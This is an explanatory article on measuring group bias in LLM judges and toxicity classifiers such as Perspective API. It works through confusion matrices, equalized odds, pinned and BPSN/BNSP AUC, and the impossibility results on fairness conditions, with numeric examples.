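# Measuring bias in LLM judges: what group fairness measures for toxicity classifiers can and cannot show

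## What an LLM judge produces and what bias can mean

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to assess a text by labelling it, scoring it, comparing it with another text or commenting on it. Companies and researchers use LLM judges to moderate social media, to rank and train other AI systems, and to help mark students' essays. In much of this work LLM judges replace people, and in moderation they also replace an older kind of software, the toxicity classifier. Since the late 2010s researchers have checked toxicity classifiers for bias against social groups, mostly by counting errors for each group, and an auditor of an LLM judge will naturally want to use the same checks. How far those checks apply depends on what the judge produces and what the auditor means by bias.

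### From toxicity classifier to LLM judge

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. A program sends it a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the program picks a threshold, say 0.7, and treats everything above it as toxic. Jigsaw defines toxic as rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool, and criticize the score because it does not track how common or severe toxicity is, or how far people agree about it. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text and does not take into account who is speaking to whom.

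Still, the design is easy to audit because each text gets one score, which is compared with one threshold. The main problem is that Jigsaw retrained the model without notice. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw will switch the service off on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool.

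An LLM judge has one more moving part. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the text to assess, C is the context (usually an instruction), ⊕ joins the two, P_LLM is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. A toxicity classifier has no C and learns its standard for toxicity from its training data. An LLM judge takes much of its standard from a prompt, which anyone can quickly rewrite, so an audit result applies to a specific combination of model and prompt.

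*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a gain, because an LLM can read a platform's policy and explain why a post breaks it. But the prompt does not fully determine what the model flags. The paper also reports research in which models tuned to follow instructions flagged too little abuse, while models trained further on human feedback flagged too much. Each kind of model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts.

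### Four kinds of output

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether deaf people can drive, and the chatbot answers: "Yes. Deaf drivers rely more on their mirrors, and they do fine." The table gives invented but typical results for four instructions to a judge.

| Output | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Does this answer demean a group? Reply yes or no. | No |
| Score | Rate the helpfulness of this answer from 1 to 5. | 4 |
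| Choice | Which is better: A (the answer above) or B ("Yes, in most countries, with an ordinary licence")? | B |
| Written verdict | Assess this answer in a sentence. | "Correct and respectful, but it leaves out the licensing rules." |

Only the label suits a classifier audit, because an auditor can compare it with a human label and mark it right or wrong, which an auditor can't do with a score of 4. The choice of B compares two texts, so we would learn little about A from it if B were excellent. Someone has to interpret the written verdict before an auditor can count it.

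Each form has variants. Gu and colleagues found score ranges from 1–3 to 0–100, and comparisons that allow a tie or distinguish "both good" from "both bad". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study, weighed scores against comparisons. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Scoring avoids this growth, but scores can miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than comparison results when the judge model changes.

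### Reward models

A reward model is a close relative of the LLM judge: a model trained on human preferences to give a response a single number, which developers then use to train other models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give the chosen response the higher number. A language model then trains to produce responses that earn high numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. The usual formula turns the gap between two rewards, r_A and r_B, into a probability that people prefer A:

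P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula gives a 50% probability that the first response is preferred when both have the same reward, and 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1. It uses only the difference between rewards, so rewards have no fixed zero, and a reward of 3 might be good for one prompt and poor for another. This kind of reward model isn't given judging instructions and outputs no explanation of its scores.

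Developers can also use an LLM judge in place of the reward model. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) used an LLM to check responses against a written list of criteria, then used the results as the reward for training two smaller models. Any bias in such a judge passes to the models trained on its rewards.

### Where LLM judges work in 2026

LLM judges probably affect the most people through content moderation. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move content enforcement on its apps to more advanced AI over the next few years. *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (Bloomberg, 2026) described the tools then being tested as built on LLMs. In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) put AI's share of Meta's content review at 50%. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content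 moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Meta aimed to raise that share above 90% for some content formats by the end of the year.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays complaints from Meta staff that these systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta says its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. These accounts could both be true, because the average error rate can fall while the rate for speakers of one language rises. Only a breakdown by group would show this. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asks the public to recommend ways of testing and auditing these systems in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

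According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), LLM judging is now the mainstream way to evaluate long outputs in AI research. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, is a careful example. An LLM scores each answer out of 100 against a reference solution, and 50 is a pass. The judge is not told which system wrote the answer. Human graders and five other LLM judges provide a check on its scores for a subset of the cases.

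Schools and exam boards are moving more cautiously. Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, describes Markly, a tool from Singapore's education ministry that helps teachers give detailed feedback. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, look back on a year of using AI judges in their organisation's comparisons of pupils' writing. South Korea is considering using AI to grade essay answers in its college entrance exam, and Jung (2026), in *Korea considers using AI to grade CSAT essay answers*, reports that the motive is fairness. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a study whose researchers concluded that LLMs cannot reliably indicate how students perform. Marking essays higher than humans do is not in itself unfair to any group, so the fairness of AI grading still needs testing.

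### Counting errors

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 comments, human reviewers find 200 that violate the rules and 800 that do not. We treat their labels as the truth for now. An LLM judge then flags some of the comments.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the judge flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of violating texts that it misses, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The judge flags the other 80% of violating texts, which is the true positive rate. The base rate is the share of all texts that violate the rules, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%.

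The base rate is a property of the comments, not the judge, but it strongly affects the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, 80 of the 240 flags, or one in three, are wrong. Real platforms have far less abuse than this. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) puts harmful content at no more than 3% of tweets. At a base rate of 3%, a judge with the same error rates would catch 24 of 30 violating comments and wrongly flag 97 of 970 acceptable ones, so four flags in five would be wrong. If two groups have different base rates, the share of wrong flags can therefore differ greatly between them even when the judge's error rates are identical for both. An auditor needs to know whether a reported gap concerns error rates or flags. Equalized odds, a common fairness standard, concerns error rates, since it requires the same false positive and true positive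 rates in every group.

When the judge returns a score, the error rates depend on where the auditor puts the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a violating comment, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a judge rates harmfulness from 1 to 5 and gives three violating comments 5, 4 and 2, and two acceptable comments 3 and 1. The violating comment scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Ties, which are common on a five-point scale, count as half.

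The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a judge rated every comment from one group half a point too harshly, the AUC within that group would not change.

### Two meanings of bias

In writing about LLM judges, "bias" can mean either unequal treatment of social groups or sensitivity to features unrelated to quality.

Bias can mean unequal treatment, the sense familiar from toxicity classifiers. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a reward model by giving it the same response twice and changing only the demographic attribute in the prompt. The reward was about 0.24 higher, on the model's own scale, when the attribute was white or male. This constant gap cancels out in training methods that compare responses only within one prompt, but it would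 distort any comparison of rewards across users.

Averages can also hide unequal treatment. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models favoured the stereotypical continuation of a text for gender and profession and the anti-stereotypical one for race and religion. The two tendencies nearly cancelled in the pooled results, so the models looked neutral.

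The irrelevant features that come up most often are the length of an answer, the order in which the judge sees two answers, the writing style, and whether the judge wrote one of them. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for twelve biases, most of them by altering something that should not matter, such as padding an answer or adding an invented book citation, and counting how often the judgment stays the same. One of the twelve, called diversity bias, concerns social identity. The prompt states, for example, that the source of one answer is homosexual. The count is limited as a measure of fairness because it doesn't show whether the changed judgments favored the group. If ten judgments in a hundred change, all ten may have gone against the group, or five against it and five in its favor.

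A judge can disadvantage a group without any information about identity. For example, an essay judge might add 0.2 points, on a scale of 1 to 5, for every 100 words. If native speakers write 500 words on average and second-language students write 350, the second-language students end up 0.3 points behind, even if human markers find the two groups' essays equally good. That is enough to fail some of those near the pass mark. Changing the name on an essay would not change its score, so a test that swaps identities would miss the problem, which has to be fixed by correcting for length.

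Perspective has a record of over-flagging African American English and LGBTQ content. Hartmann and colleagues suspect a similar cause, with the model reacting to surface features such as identity terms and dialect markers, but they cannot confirm it because Jigsaw never documented how it gathered its labels. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found a more complicated pattern in reward models, whose preference between standard and African American English changed with the topic. When the models scored word fragments on their own, they gave *higher* rewards to those found only in dialect texts than to those found only in standard English, so a penalty on dialect words cannot explain the results.

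### Targets, authors and raters

A moderation system described as "biased against Black people" might mishandle comments about Black people or comments by Black people. The targeted group is the people a text is about, the author group is the people who wrote it, and the rater group is the people whose labels serve as the reference. Terms vary across the literature. Garg and colleagues, for instance, use "vulnerable", "target" and "protected" group interchangeably for people subjected to abuse.

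An audit of one of these groups cannot show whether the judge is biased against the others. Suppose a judge sees 200 acceptable comments about Muslims and 200 about Christians, and wrongly flags 20 of each. The false positive rate is 10% for both targeted groups, so the audit finds no gap. Suppose also that each batch contains 50 comments in African American English, which account for 15 of its 20 wrong flags. If the same 400 comments are grouped by the author's dialect, the false positive rate is 30% for African American English and about 3% for everything else.

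The rater group affects both calculations, because the raters decide what counts as acceptable. If the raters and the judge both mistake harmless dialect for abuse, those flags count as correct, and the measured false positive rate goes down. The same thing can happen when software replaces the raters. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who trained models on labels from Perspective and then used Perspective to evaluate them, so a model that had learned Perspective's mistakes was marked correct for repeating them.

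## Group fairness measures for toxicity classifiers

A group measure computes a rate, such as the false positive rate, for each group and compares the results. Researchers have proposed several such rates, and a classifier can pass on one but fail on another. Jigsaw's toxicity researchers, who designed most of the measures used in this field, applied them to the groups that comments targeted, because they usually knew what a comment was about but not who had written it.

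### Four conditions for equal treatment

Let Y be the true label of a comment (1 if toxic, 0 if acceptable), Ŷ the classifier's decision (1 if it flags the comment) and A the group that the comment is about. The false positive rate for group a is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), where the bar means "given".

Demographic parity requires the same share of flags in groups a and b, whatever the true labels:

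P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds compares the groups only among comments with the same true label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 0 this means equal false positive rates, and with y = 1 equal true positive rates. Equal opportunity, from the same paper, keeps only the second requirement. Hardt and colleagues had loans and college places in mind, where Y = 1 is the outcome people want, but in moderation Y = 1 is the bad outcome. Equal true positive rates then protect the people whom toxic comments attack, and equal false positive rates protect anyone who wants to discuss the group normally. An auditor who reads that a toxicity classifier satisfies "equal opportunity" should check which of the two rates the claim refers to.

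Predictive parity looks at the flagged comments and requires that the same share of them be toxic in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

That share is the positive predictive value (PPV). In the following invented example, a classifier has screened 200 comments about each of two groups.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 100 | 40 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 80 | 32 |
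| Acceptable comments | 100 | 160 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 20 | 32 |
| Share of all comments flagged | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| PPV | 80% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, and therefore equal opportunity. It fails demographic parity and predictive parity because the groups' base rates differ (50% and 20%).

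Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. A classifier that made no mistakes would fail it in this example, because it would flag 100 comments about group a and 40 about group b. A classifier can also pass it while flagging comments accurately in one group and at random in the other, as long as the totals match. However, demographic parity is the only one of the four conditions that an auditor can check without human labels.

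All four measures use only decisions, groups and, in most cases, true labels, so an outsider can test a system whose workings are secret. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" and prove that two systems can produce identical statistics for different reasons, one of which we might consider fair and the other not. An auditor therefore can't determine what caused a gap between groups from these statistics alone.

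### Identity terms and templates

Before *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), Jigsaw knew that its early model gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The paper traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

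To measure the effect, the researchers wrote sentence templates with a slot for an identity term and put 50 different terms in the slot. "Muslim people are just like everyone else" is acceptable whichever group it names, and "I hate all" followed by any group is toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same sentences, a difference between two terms must come from the terms. (HateCheck, a later suite of test sentences, covers more kinds of hateful and harmless speech.)

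The first measure adds up how far each term's false positive rate lies from the overall rate:

False Positive Equality Difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|, summed over all terms t

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable sentences with "Canadian", 4% of those with "elderly" and 24% of those with "gay". The overall rate is 10%, and the absolute differences from it sum to 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.28. A sum of zero means that every term has the same rate. The sum grows with the number of terms, so it can only compare models tested on the same list. It also ignores direction, so "Canadian" adds 0.08 even though its rate is below the overall rate. A matching sum uses false negative rates.

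Dixon and colleagues then tried to fix the model by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They matched the lengths of the passages to those of the comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. For a control model, they added 4,620 random passages.

| Model | Sum for false positives | Sum for false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 |
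| Control | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| Corrected | 52.94 | 30.73 |

A sum over 50 terms can't exceed 50 in a single model, so these figures presumably pool the ten copies of each model that the researchers trained. The correction removed 29% of the false positive variation, and the control shows that extra text alone would not have produced this reduction. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

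Dixon and colleagues also distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. Suppose a model scores every comment containing "gay" too high. A website that deletes high-scoring comments will make the subject hard to discuss. If a website instead holds every comment until a moderator has read it, and uses the scores only to decide which to read first, it will publish those comments earlier and other comments later. Group measures describe the model, so an auditor still has to find out how the website uses the scores.

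### The rise and fall of pinned AUC

Error rates depend on a threshold, and Perspective let its users choose the threshold, so Dixon and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't need one. The AUC meets that requirement, but they showed with simulated scores that computing it separately for each group can miss the bias completely. In their example, a model scores comments containing "short" much higher than comments containing "tall" or "average", whether or not the comments are toxic. The AUC within each of the three sets is still 0.93, because toxic comments usually score above harmless ones from the same set. Pooling the sets lowers the AUC to 0.79, which indicates a problem but doesn't identify the group affected.

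Their solution, pinned AUC, mixes the comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset and computes the AUC of the mixture. It was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short", so it identified "short" as the affected group.

Two years later, Borkan, Dixon and other Jigsaw researchers advised against using pinned AUC on real data. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), they removed half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay" without changing the model. Pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the model had improved.

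This happens because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, one for each kind of pair. The harmless comment in a pair can come from the group or from the general sample, and so can the toxic comment. Each kind is weighted by its share of all pairs, which is 25% in the balanced test set. The early model did worst on pairs of a harmless sentence about gay people and a toxic sentence from the general sample. Removing half of those harmless sentences cuts the weight of such pairs to about 17%, which raises the average.

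In real comments, the proportion of toxic text differs between groups, so pinned AUC would not separate the model's bias from the effect of the data's make-up. The solution was to report the components separately instead of averaging them.

### Five measures in place of one

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed five measures in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They call comments about the group being tested the "subgroup" and all other comments the "background". Toxic comments are "positive" and harmless ones are "negative". Three of the measures are AUCs, which differ in whether the positive and negative comments come from the subgroup or the background.

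| Measure | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | A low value warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | Confusion within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Subgroup | Background | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | Subgroup | False negatives for the group |

The other two, the Average Equality Gaps, compare comments that have the *same* true label, so a fair model should not be able to tell them apart:

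Positive gap = ½ − P(a toxic background comment scores above a toxic subgroup comment)

Negative gap = ½ − P(a harmless background comment scores above a harmless subgroup comment)

Both run from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 is ideal. A positive value means that comments about the group tend to score higher. (The paper also gives a definition by integral which, taken literally, has the opposite sign, so anyone reusing code should test it on a known case.)

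Here is a test set small enough to work through by hand.

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.80 |
| Subgroup | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.95 |

Both toxic subgroup comments score above both harmless ones, so all four pairs are in the right order and the Subgroup AUC is 1.0. The BPSN AUC compares the background's toxic scores, 0.70 and 0.80, with the subgroup's harmless scores, 0.60 and 0.75. Three of the four pairs are in the right order (all but 0.70 and 0.75), so the value is 0.75. The BNSP AUC compares the subgroup's toxic scores, 0.90 and 0.95, with the background's harmless scores, 0.10 and 0.20, and is 1.0. No background comment scores above a subgroup comment with the same label, so both gaps are ½ − 0 = 0.5, the maximum.

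At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes no mistakes on the background comments but flags every harmless comment about the subgroup. An auditor who looked only at the Subgroup AUC would see a perfect score. No single threshold avoids all errors, because one harmless subgroup comment scores 0.75 and one toxic background comment scores 0.70. Using two thresholds would avoid them, for example 0.5 for the background and 0.8 for the subgroup. Hardt and colleagues propose this kind of correction, though it requires the system to know which group each comment is about.

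The gaps detect smaller shifts than the AUCs do. In one simulation by Borkan and colleagues, comments about a group scored slightly too high, with a BPSN AUC of 0.99 and both gaps at 0.42. A single threshold could still separate toxic from harmless comments almost perfectly, so the bias might never affect a decision. The gaps also don't measure how far apart the scores are. If harmless comments score 0.01 in the background and 0.02 in the subgroup, the negative gap is 0.5, the same as in the example above. A large gap with a high BPSN AUC is therefore a reason to look at the scores themselves before reporting a problem. All five measures can also miss a difference in spread. In another simulation, scores for the subgroup varied more widely around the same centre, and the measures stayed close to their ideal values.

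### What the measures found in Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used the templates to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained using Dixon and colleagues' correction.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, sixth model | Negative gap, first model | Negative gap, sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
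| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 is worse than guessing, meaning a random harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" was more likely than not to get a higher toxicity score than a random toxic sentence without it. The Subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so checking each group separately would have shown almost no problem.

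The correction brought the scores of most harmless sentences about gay people below those of most toxic sentences, but the negative gap hardly changed. Harmless sentences with "homosexual" still scored above nearly all other harmless sentences, though by a smaller margin, and the gap grew for "bisexual." Whether this matters depends on how a site uses the scores. A site that removes comments above 0.9 would probably see a large improvement, but a site that ranks all comments by score would still place these harmless comments toward the toxic end.

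Templates are simple and contain only the words that someone thought to include, so Borkan and colleagues also built a test set of 1.8 million real comments from news sites that used the Civil Comments platform. Human raters labelled all of the comments for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the identities mentioned. The identity labels captured phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss.

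The real comments showed more bias than the templates. The AUCs were lower and varied more between groups, and the groups with the worst results were largely those with poor results on the templates. For many groups the negative gap was above zero and the positive gap below it, meaning that harmless comments about the group scored too high and toxic ones too low. This brings the two sets of scores closer together, so no threshold separates them well.

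The correction also had a narrow effect on real comments. Results improved for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the new training text, but barely changed across comments of all lengths. Results for groups for which Jigsaw had added no text, such as black and Asian people, did not improve even on short comments. A developer who had tested only on templates would have overestimated the correction's effect, because templates are short and use the terms it targeted.

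### One number or several

Five measures for each of twenty groups make a hundred numbers, and developers like to have one. In 2019 Jigsaw ran a public contest on the Kaggle platform and scored the entries with a generalised mean. As the survey by Garg and colleagues sets it out, each of the three AUCs is first combined across the groups:

M = (average of m_t^p over all groups t)^(1/p)

Here m_t is the AUC for group t. Jigsaw set p to −5, which pulls the mean toward the worst group. For AUCs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60, the ordinary mean is 0.83 and the generalised mean is 0.72. The final score is the average of the three results and the overall AUC. Researchers still report generalised means for hate speech detectors, for example in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

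Combining the AUCs is a problem because they often move in opposite directions. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained one model on ordinary comments and another only on comments that mentioned no identity. The overall AUC was 0.970 for the first and 0.973 for the second. For comments about gay people, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.94, which looks like a reduction in bias, but the BNSP AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.93 and the Subgroup AUC from 0.86 to 0.82. A plausible explanation is that a model trained without such comments tends to classify them as harmless, so it wrongly flags fewer harmless comments but misses more toxic ones. This was a small project, but later work found the same trade-off.

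In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model on Civil Comments and then retrained it with extra weight on comments from rare groups. The BPSN AUC rose for all eight groups tested, and the BNSP AUC fell for each of the four groups with enough toxic comments to measure it. For comments about white people, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88 and the BNSP AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

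Surana's more worrying result is that the retraining that raised the BPSN AUC also widened a gap in error rates. At a threshold of 0.5, the original model's error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for comments about white people than for the background. After retraining, the difference was 21.7 points. The retrained model also gave 3.8% of the harmless comments about white people a toxicity probability above 0.99, while the original gave none of them a probability that high. A site that automatically removes only the most certain cases would have been better off with the original. The BPSN AUC didn't reflect this because a badly misjudged comment lowers it only through the number of pairs that end up in the wrong order, and improvements in the other comments outweighed those pairs. Choosing a separate threshold for each group didn't fix the original model either. It narrowed the gap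 for comments about white people by 0.2 points and widened the gap for comments about Muslims by 1.9.

So an auditor who already knows the threshold should report error rates at that threshold first. The AUC measures are most useful for a model that many people will use in different ways, as people did with Perspective.

### Why the conditions conflict

No amount of engineering will satisfy all the conditions at once when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows this with an equation that links the error rates to the PPV. Take n comments about a group with base rate p. The classifier correctly flags TPR × p × n of them. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, then for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of acceptable comments, (1 − p) × n, gives the false positive rate:

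FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates must differ whenever p differs.

For realistic base rates, we can use the Civil Comments data, in which raters judged 28.38% of the comments mentioning homosexual people toxic, 13.68% of those mentioning women, and 8% of all comments. Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 comments mentioning homosexual people and 10,000 mentioning women, with a PPV and a true positive rate of 0.8 for each group.

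| | Homosexual people | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,838 | 1,368 |
| Correct flags (80% of toxic comments) | 2,270 | 1,094 |
| Wrong flags (20% of all flags) | 568 | 274 |
| Acceptable comments | 7,162 | 8,632 |
| False positive rate | 7.9% | 3.2% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct for both groups, but a harmless comment about gay people is 2.5 times as likely to be flagged as one about women. If the developer instead equalized the false positive rates at 5% and kept the true positive rates at 80%, moderators would find that about 14% of the flags on comments about gay people were wrong, compared with 28% for comments about women.

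Chouldechova's example is COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal PPVs was bound to have unequal error rates.

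In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, so it applies even when nobody sets a threshold. They consider three conditions. Calibration within groups means that 70% of the comments scored 0.7 in each group are toxic, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that toxic comments have the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class means the same for harmless comments. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores are perfect.

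The proof needs only averages. Let x be the average score of toxic comments and y that of harmless ones, the same in both groups because of the two balance conditions. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, and therefore p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

If y is above zero, then p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If y is zero, every harmless comment scores 0 and x must be 1, so prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if the conditions hold approximately, then the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

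Differences in base rates are sometimes used to excuse a biased classifier, but they can explain only a limited gap in false positive rates. In the example above, they explain a ratio of 2.5 when the PPVs and true positive rates are equal. If an auditor finds false positive rates of 30% and 3%, base rates alone cannot be responsible. The base rates may also be unreliable, because they come from human labels and depend on how the comments were collected. Borkan and colleagues, for example, used models to preselect some comments so that raters would see enough mentions of identity. The templates avoid the conflict because half of the sentences for each term are toxic, which makes the base rates equal.

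Since the conditions can't all hold, someone has to choose which to prioritize. For automatic removal, I think equal false positive rates are the natural priority, because a wrong flag hurts the people whose harmless comments are removed. When a flag only sends a comment to a human moderator, there is a better case for prioritizing predictive parity.

### What each measure takes for granted

The measures differ in what an auditor must have in hand before computing them.

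| Measure | Output needed | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decision | None |
| Equalized odds | Decision | Toxic and acceptable comments |
| Equal opportunity | Decision | Toxic comments |
| Predictive parity | Decision | Flagged comments only |
| Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC | Score | Toxic and acceptable comments |
| Average Equality Gaps | Score | Toxic comments for one gap, acceptable comments for the other |
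| Calibration within groups | Score that states a probability | Comments across the range of scores |

Every measure except demographic parity assumes that the labels are right. Borkan and colleagues call this a significant assumption that doesn't always hold. To address this, they used templates, whose labels are true by construction, and had many raters label the real comments. Neither method helps if the classifier shares a bias with most of the raters.

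The AUC measures assume a score fine enough to rank comments. If a system returns only yes or no, two comments that get the same decision are tied, and with each tie counted as half a BPSN AUC becomes

½ × (1 + background TPR − subgroup FPR)

Calibration goes beyond error rates because it requires the score to work as a probability. In Surana's original model, scores were off by about 1 percentage point on average for background comments, but by 9 for comments about white people and 14 for comments about Jewish people. The average across all comments was 1.3 points, which hid these differences.

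All the measures assume that the auditor has chosen the groups and knows which one each comment concerns. Jigsaw's term list came from American debates. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues found in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) that Perspective scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17. An audit based on Jigsaw's original list could not have found this difference. The researchers instead searched 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico, for words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective rated toxic, then put those words into template sentences to see which ones raised the score.

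Mistakes in assigning comments to groups usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a classifier's actual false positive rate is 30% for comments about a group and 10% for other comments, and one in five of the acceptable comments tagged as about the group is really about something else. The measured rate for the group will be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) develops a training method meant to keep AUCs similar across groups despite such mistakes.

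Group fairness measures are also less reliable for small groups. Surana's test set of 20,000 comments included 276 about white people and 83 about Jewish people. Surana left out groups with fewer than 50 comments, such as Hindus and atheists, so the audit has no results for them. If a group has 50 acceptable comments, a single wrong flag changes its false positive rate by two percentage points. Surana therefore recomputed every measure on 1,000 random resamples of the test set and reported the range that contained 95% of the results, which is good practice for any audit of this kind. If the range for a difference between groups includes zero, the difference may be due to chance.

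Group averages can also hide how a classifier treats an individual comment. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) compare the scores a sentence gets when only the identity it mentions is changed. They found toxicity classifiers that labeled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic.

### Perspective since 2019

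Later researchers kept finding group differences in Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues list findings that it missed much hate against marginalised groups, rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and scored a Hindi insult 0.10 but its English equivalent 0.97. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so they never gave the probability that ordinary text was toxic. In Civil Comments, 8% of comments are toxic.

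The unannounced retraining has also made old results hard to compare. When researchers rescored the outputs of 37 language models with a newer version of Perspective, the models' toxicity ranking changed. After the service closes at the end of December 2026, nobody will be able to repeat such a check. Jigsaw offers users no direct help in moving to another tool.

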